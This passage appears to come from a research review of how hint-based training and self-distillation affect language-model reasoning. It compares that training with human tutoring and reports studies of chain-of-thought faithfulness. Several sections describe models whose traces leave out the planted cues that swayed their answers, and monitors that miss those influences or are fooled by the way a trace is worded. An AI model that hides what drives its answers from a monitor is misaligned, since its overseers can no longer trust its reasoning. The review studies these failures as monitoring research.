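In the last two settings, the method improved detectability but did little to make the models resist bad influences. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because one measure counts any trace that contains the guessed number, even if the trace only states it as the answer. An explicit mention is stronger evidence, and in the third setting CoT Gradient kept the rate of explicit mentions stable while ordinary training lowered it. Jia and colleagues did not combine the method with hints or self-distillation, but a trainer probably could, since the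 method changes only the update.

Better answers don't necessarily come with more faithful traces. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* found that rewards for faithfulness conflicted with rewards for correct answers in the experiment that rewarded reasoning other models could follow. Training on problems like those in the test raised accuracy without making the traces more faithful.

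Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found a similar separation across 12 open models and 7,186 problems. They inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful only if the reasoning agreed with the answer, or explained any change of mind, both with and without the inserted argument. The argument also had to change the model's conclusion or answer. They found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't match. Accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness, and adding reinforcement learning after supervised training sometimes reduced faithfulness without reducing accuracy.

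This test is a poor fit for models trained to correct mistakes. If a model notices the flaw in the inserted argument, explains it and returns to its original answer, its output is unfaithful under the definition because its conclusion has not changed. Yet such training aims to teach models to recover from bad steps in this way.

### When training shortens the reasoning

Self-distillation often makes traces shorter, which could remove information that readers need. To test the effect of length, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used three methods to train three thinking models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The first method cut off attempts at a fixed limit, the second gave the model a target length, and the third rewarded attempts that were shorter than others at the same problem. The second method used three different targets, so there were 15 combinations of model and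 training.

The faithfulness score measures how much a trace helps another model predict the original model's other answers. The predictor sees one case, such as a patient's medical record, along with the original model's answer, and predicts the original model's answer for a similar patient, both with and without the trace. If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the score is (0.72 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 30% of the possible improvement.

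Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. These three examples show how much the results varied.

| Model and training | Reduction in trace length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, relative length | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, relative length | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Inconsistent answers, more than missing information, accounted for the losses in faithfulness. The trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and no trace can fully predict an inconsistent model's answers. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46). On one set of diabetes records, Olmo's consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and its faithfulness score from 76.7% to 11.8%. Olmo still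 named blood glucose as the main factor in its traces, but its answers followed glucose less reliably.

Detectability held up better. To measure it, the researchers added an influence to the prompt, such as information about the user's political views, and had a monitor read the trace for signs that the influence had changed the answer. The monitor's score rises with how often it catches a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. For users' views, the score for every trained model was within 0.08 of the original model's or higher, even with traces up to 70% shorter.

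The exception was medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular diagnosis. With the shortest target length, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Some traces no longer mentioned the remark. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with the model's own diagnosis, which gave the monitor no evidence that it had affected the answer. The drop was related to how much training had shortened a model's traces, not to their final length.

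Kaur and colleagues' self-distilled models wrote answers about 20% shorter on average, a much smaller reduction than most of these. That shortening alone would probably do little harm to detectability. But a teacher that has the solution also directly changes what the student writes, while a reward for brevity does so only indirectly.

### What a planted cue can and cannot test

Many studies of faithfulness add a misleading cue, often called a "hint," to the prompt and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. The hints in step-level correction are given during training and are absent from the test prompt, so the trace can't be checked for mentioning them in the same way. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning is independent of the help it had in training.

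Planted-cue tests can still show whether a model's traces mention what affects its answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the cue but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither the trace nor the answer contained such words. A monitor that reads only the answer would miss most of these influences, and one that reads the trace would still miss some. The test searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern," so some matches may not be real acknowledgments. Young also notes that classifying responses differently can change a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points.

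*Lie to Me* (2026), another study of planted cues, cites evidence that different measures of faithfulness give conflicting results on the same data. The format of the trace may be one reason. Some tests alter a step and check whether the answer changes, but traces often end by restating the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models responded mainly to this restatement. In one 7-billion-parameter model, altering the end of the trace had about seven times the effect of altering the middle. In the multiplication example, changing 68 to 58 would reveal little if the trace still ended with "the total is 408." The paper warns that models trained to score individual steps could have the same weakness and reward a step for agreeing with the answer, whether or not the step helped produce that answer.

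In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness can't substitute for evidence of monitorability, or vice versa.

In the first, a 14-billion-parameter model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with writing that it had found a flaw. Suppressing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used. But three other models, acting as a jury, judged the analyses poorly, even when given the correct answer. They agreed with human ratings 42% of the time, while rating every analysis "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted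 a memory error that could not have happened.

In the second, an appeal to authority in the prompt sometimes changed a model's answer, and a monitor reliably identified when it had. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the trace contributed anything. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity also failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the effect, so the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which property they are claiming, what they examined, and which links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict they tested and which they assumed.

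### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure faithfulness before and after training with hints. Qiu and Agarwal come close by asking whether a student uses the corrections it has learned to predict when it no longer has the solution, which they say earlier analyses had not tested. But their question is about hint dependence, and a student could use a correction without help and still write a misleading account of how it reached its answer.

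A direct test would train several copies of one thinking model on the same problems. One copy would get only outcome rewards. Each of the others would also learn from a teacher that saw either a short hint at the faulty step, a full solution, or irrelevant text of the same length. The controls that Zhang and colleagues used, with either no hint or another problem's answer, would also be useful. Researchers would then test the original model and every copy on new problems without hints.

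| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Are the steps valid? | People check each step without knowing which model wrote it. |
| Does the answer depend on the steps? | Change an intermediate result, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. |
| When does the model settle on an answer? | Stop the trace at several points and ask for the answer immediately. |
| Can a reader detect an influence? | Plant a cue, then compare a monitor that reads the trace with one that sees only the answer. |
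| Does the model still rely on its training hints? | Put the hint back, and count references to a solution the model hasn't seen. |

If correction teaches a model to justify answers it has already chosen, copies trained with full solutions should settle on an answer earlier than copies trained with irrelevant text, and changing their written steps should affect their answers less. Changing the steps should instead affect answers more after training than before if correction teaches the model to reason through them.

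Improvement in the model's ability could confound these results. If a model learns to solve a problem without writing anything down, its answers would depend less on the written steps even if training had not encouraged rationalizing. The fairest comparison would use problems that every copy still fails when answering immediately but can often solve when it writes out its reasoning. The researchers would also need to sample each answer several times, because a copy that had only become less consistent could look less faithful.

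## How far the comparison with human learners holds

The predictions from tutoring research assume that people and language models benefit from help for similar reasons. Two older lines of machine-learning research that borrowed more directly from human teaching are useful for checking this assumption, because researchers know exactly what the learner does with the help. One produced a program that learns algebra from a tutor, and the other produced a mathematical theory of what a teacher's remarks contribute.

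### A program that learns from a tutor

SimStudent, from Carnegie Mellon University, learns to solve equations from the same kind of software that tutors people. It is not a language model. It learns separate rules, each specifying where to look, when to act and what to do. For 3x + 1 = x + 4, a rule might be to look at the left side, check that it contains a constant, and subtract that constant from both sides. SimStudent starts with a library of general algebraic operations but no rules for when to use them.

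A demonstrated step gives SimStudent an example for one rule and a counterexample for all the others. SimStudent then adjusts the rules so that each covers its own examples and excludes its counterexamples. For instance, if a rule's examples come from different columns of the worksheet, its condition may widen from "first column" to "any column."

Matsuda, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Why Tutored Problem Solving May Be Better Than Example Study*, compared three ways of teaching the program:

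- In diligent learning, SimStudent sees a correct demonstration of every step and learns from each one.
- In example study, it sees the same demonstrations but learns only from steps that its existing rules can't reproduce. The researchers compare this to a student who explains a worked example.
- In tutored problem solving, it attempts each step itself. A commercial Cognitive Tutor marks every rule it tries as right or wrong, and demonstrates the step only if no rule works.

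The researchers trained each version on 20 problems, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this with five sets of training problems. The score for a step is the share of applicable rules that give a correct move. If two rules give correct moves and six give wrong ones, the score is 0.25.

| Teaching method | Average test score | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored problem solving | 0.78 | 11.6 |
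| Diligent learning | 0.72 | 21.0 |
| Example study | 0.66 | 16.0 |

Tutoring worked best because SimStudent made mistakes and kept them as counterexamples. The versions that learned only from demonstrations sometimes skipped steps, starting a new operation before they had finished writing out the current equation, which the tutored version never did. In a control run, the tutor still rejected wrong moves and SimStudent still tried again, but the skipped steps returned when it no longer stored those moves as counterexamples.

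The tutored version had fewer wrong rules, but it more often had no correct rule for a test step. Matsuda and colleagues suggest starting with examples, so the program acquires rules quickly, and then switching to tutoring to correct them. Research on people gives this some support. According to *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, adding examples to Cognitive Tutors helped students across eight studies, mainly by saving time.

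The SimStudent simulation supports the idea that a learner benefits from having its own mistakes corrected, even when it is told only whether it was right or wrong. But SimStudent can restrict one rule without changing the others. A language model has no separate rules of this kind, so correcting one mistake may also change its behavior elsewhere.

### Help that shapes learning but not the final decision

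The term "privileged information" comes from Vapnik and Vashist's theory in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). In the standard theory of machine learning, a learner receives examples and their correct labels. Vapnik and Vashist added a teacher who also supplies explanations, comments and comparisons during training. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give the example of a program that learns to detect cancer in images of tissue. During training, each image comes with a pathologist's written report, which the program won't have when it is used.

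The original method extends the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes and tries to keep every training example a set distance from it, on the correct side. Some examples fall short, and the shortfall is called slack:

label × score ≥ 1 − slack

The label is +1 for cancer and −1 for healthy tissue, and the score is the program's output for the image. If an image of cancer scores 0.3, its slack is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An ordinary support vector machine has to estimate both the boundary and the slack of every image, so 1,000 images add 1,000 unknowns.

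Vapnik and Vashist's method instead predicts the slack from the teacher's remarks. If a report describes a sample as ambiguous, the program could avoid bending the boundary to fit that image. The final rule uses only the image, so the program doesn't need reports after training.

If the learner were given the ideal slack values, its error would shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, instead of 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov calculate that about 320 examples could then be enough where 100,000 would otherwise be needed. No real teacher knows those values, so the actual gain depends on how well the remarks indicate which examples are difficult.

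Self-distillation uses privileged information differently from the 2009 method. In the 2009 method, the teacher's remarks affect how strictly the learner has to fit each example, while the correct label stays the same. In self-distillation, the solution changes the predictions that the student has to match, so the student can learn details of the solution. Robert and Qader adopt the older theory's rule that such help should improve learning and not be copied.

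Vapnik and Izmailov added a second, more direct method to the older theory. It transfers knowledge from the teacher's explanations into the student's decision rule, which is closer to distillation. For language models, *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes three ways to use the better-informed copy, and matching it is only one of them. A trainer could, for example, use a solution only to decide which steps need correction, and get the correction from somewhere else.

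### Where people and models differ

A student can ignore a hint, copy it, or work out why it is right. Shih and colleagues' study of bottom-out hints suggests that this choice affects how much the student learns. A model in self-distillation has no such choice, because the update changes its weights whether or not the model could have made sense of the correction.

Models can learn to be selective about guidance in their prompts. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) trained models on misleading instructions for solving a task. At first this made them better at overriding bad guidance but less able to benefit from good guidance. On AIME problems, reinforcement learning then raised the effect of good guidance from −3.3 to +6.7 points while keeping some of the resistance to bad guidance. This skill lets a model choose how to use guidance while answering, but not which corrections will change its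 weights.

The usual explanation of why worked examples help people centers on limited working memory, which has no established equivalent in language models. The nearest evidence comes from Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, who kept problems the same and changed only their presentation. Shuffling the sentences of several problems together lowered average accuracy on word problems across five open models from 89.5% to 55.1%. Having to remember three words at the same time, which would burden a person's working memory, made no difference on word problems (88.3% without the words and 88.5% with them) but lowered accuracy on analogies from 45.0% to 38.5%.

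These results are about how models answer questions, not how they learn from them, which is the subject of cognitive load theory. Training updates a language model's weights after an attempt is over, so a long search doesn't interfere with learning as it can for a human beginner. Worked solutions may still help a model, but probably for a different reason, such as giving it correct solutions to problems it would otherwise never solve.

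People also learn more when they explain a step to themselves, but most training methods require nothing similar. In self-distillation, the student never sees the solution, and the teacher usually writes nothing. Even a model that is given a solution may not work through it. Qiu and Agarwal examined hard problems that a model could solve only with the solution in its prompt. A third of these successes closely copied the solution, and fewer than half were complete, self-contained derivations. STaR and critique-conditioned self-distillation come closer to self-explanation because a model must write out reasons. But STaR's model already has the answer, and the best critiques came from a separate, much stronger model.

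A language model is rarely a beginner in the way a human student can be. Its original training covered a vast amount of text, so it may have most of the relevant knowledge even when it fails at a problem. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this makes it hard to have a model play a struggling student, since the model tends to drift back toward expert answers. A low success rate may therefore be weaker evidence of missing knowledge in a model than in a student who has just met the topic.

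### How the predictions fared

Research on people suggested four predictions about models. Two of them made more than one claim, so the table has six rows.

| Prediction | Result in models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting fewer turns will not by itself reduce hint dependence. | Untested | HINT-SD changed which turns it corrected as well as how many. |
| Phasing hints out will work better than keeping them to the end. | Supported when the reduction follows the model's progress, but not for fixed schedules | *Teach to Learn*, AutoScaffold |
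| A short hint will produce better transfer than a full solution. | Weakly supported, in larger models | Tian and colleagues |
| Correcting a model's own failures will work better than training it on solutions first. | Supported | InT |
| Correcting its own failures will work better than correcting another model's. | Untested | No direct comparison |
| Full solutions will help weak models most and may harm strong ones. | Mixed | Tian and colleagues for; Kaur and colleagues, Han and colleagues against |

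*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence on phasing out hints. Its name comes from the educational idea of temporary support. A larger model, GPT-5.5, reads a student model's training attempts and writes advice for each type of task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the student often put away only the first of two objects, so the advice covered how to find and place the second. GPT-5.5 revises the advice every ten training steps, and at most half of the groups of attempts include it. The researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter student without advice.

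| Advice during training | Success without advice |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Revised regularly, in at most half of the groups | 93.9% |
| Revised regularly, in every group | 86.0% |
| Fixed advice from an earlier method | 78.6% |

Constant help removed the whole benefit, as one would expect if the student had come to depend on it. But the comparison mainly shows the value of practice without help. In one run, help fell almost to zero halfway through training and then increased again for the hardest type of task, so it did not simply fade. A version that gave constant help in half of the groups would show whether adjusting the amount matters. In mathematics, the method averaged 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for GRPO and 70.0% for SAGE, so the large gain in household tasks may not be typical.

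Evidence for short hints is weak partly because the form of the help sometimes seems to matter more than its relevance. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, averaged over five model settings, a teacher model did better when given an unrelated problem and its solution than when given the correct answer to the actual problem. Research on tutoring gives no reason to expect this, since a student who asked for help and got the solution to another problem would usually be worse off.

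The prediction about a model's own failures has better support. InT's single-step repairs led to much higher scores than copying reference solutions. *AutoScaffold* reproduces earlier results that agree. LUFFY, which trains a model on reference reasoning it did not write, left a 4-billion-parameter model 5.2 points below its starting average in mathematics, while GRPO raised that average by 2.9 points. However, the reason may differ from the one for human learners. Students who try a problem first learn what the explanation has to solve, whereas a model that trains on its own attempts also avoids imitating an unfamiliar style.

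### Expertise reversal or a lost habit of checking

Self-distillation with full solutions harmed thinking models, which reason well without help, more reliably than it harmed models that answer directly. This resembles expertise reversal, in which detailed help holds back people who already know the method. No study appears to have directly tested expertise reversal in language-model training, so the connection is only a hypothesis.

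One of Qiu and Agarwal's experiments fits the comparison with human learners. They started from about 150 points where each of three Qwen3 models had just made a mistake, and compared using the student's own predictions to choose how to continue with using those of a teacher that had the solution. The teacher's choices raised the smallest model's success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. They made no clear difference to the two larger models, which went from 73.7% to 74.3% and from 80.5% to 79.3%. But the larger models had less room to improve, and the experiment involved no training.

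Among the four Qwen3 thinking models that Kaur and colleagues trained, the weakest lost most and the strongest lost least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill made a model vulnerable. In one of these models, turning thinking off during training also prevented almost all of the loss, although the model's knowledge was the same, so expertise alone can't explain the harm.

Human learners reconcile the help they receive with what they already know. This mechanism doesn't fit well either, because a student model that never receives the help has nothing to reconcile.

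A rival explanation is that the training weakens the habit of checking. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of losing that habit without giving any model a solution. They had five models write correct reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed, then trained each model on 800 of its own traces. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for all five, including from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter version. In their other study, training the 7-billion-parameter version on its own ordinary answers lowered its accuracy on the same test by only about 4 points.

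The models received no help in this experiment, so redundant help can't have caused these losses. Weak models lost accuracy too. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, although on a thirty-question test that is only a drop from five correct answers to one. The experiment shows that losing the habit of checking is enough to cause large drops in accuracy, but not that it causes all of the harm in self-distillation.

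An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. A trainer could sort problems by how often one thinking model already solves them, then train separate copies of the model on the easy and hard groups, with a teacher that sees either full solutions or only the problems. Showing the teacher full solutions should do harm mainly in the easy group if expertise reversal is responsible, but in both groups if the model is losing its habit of checking.
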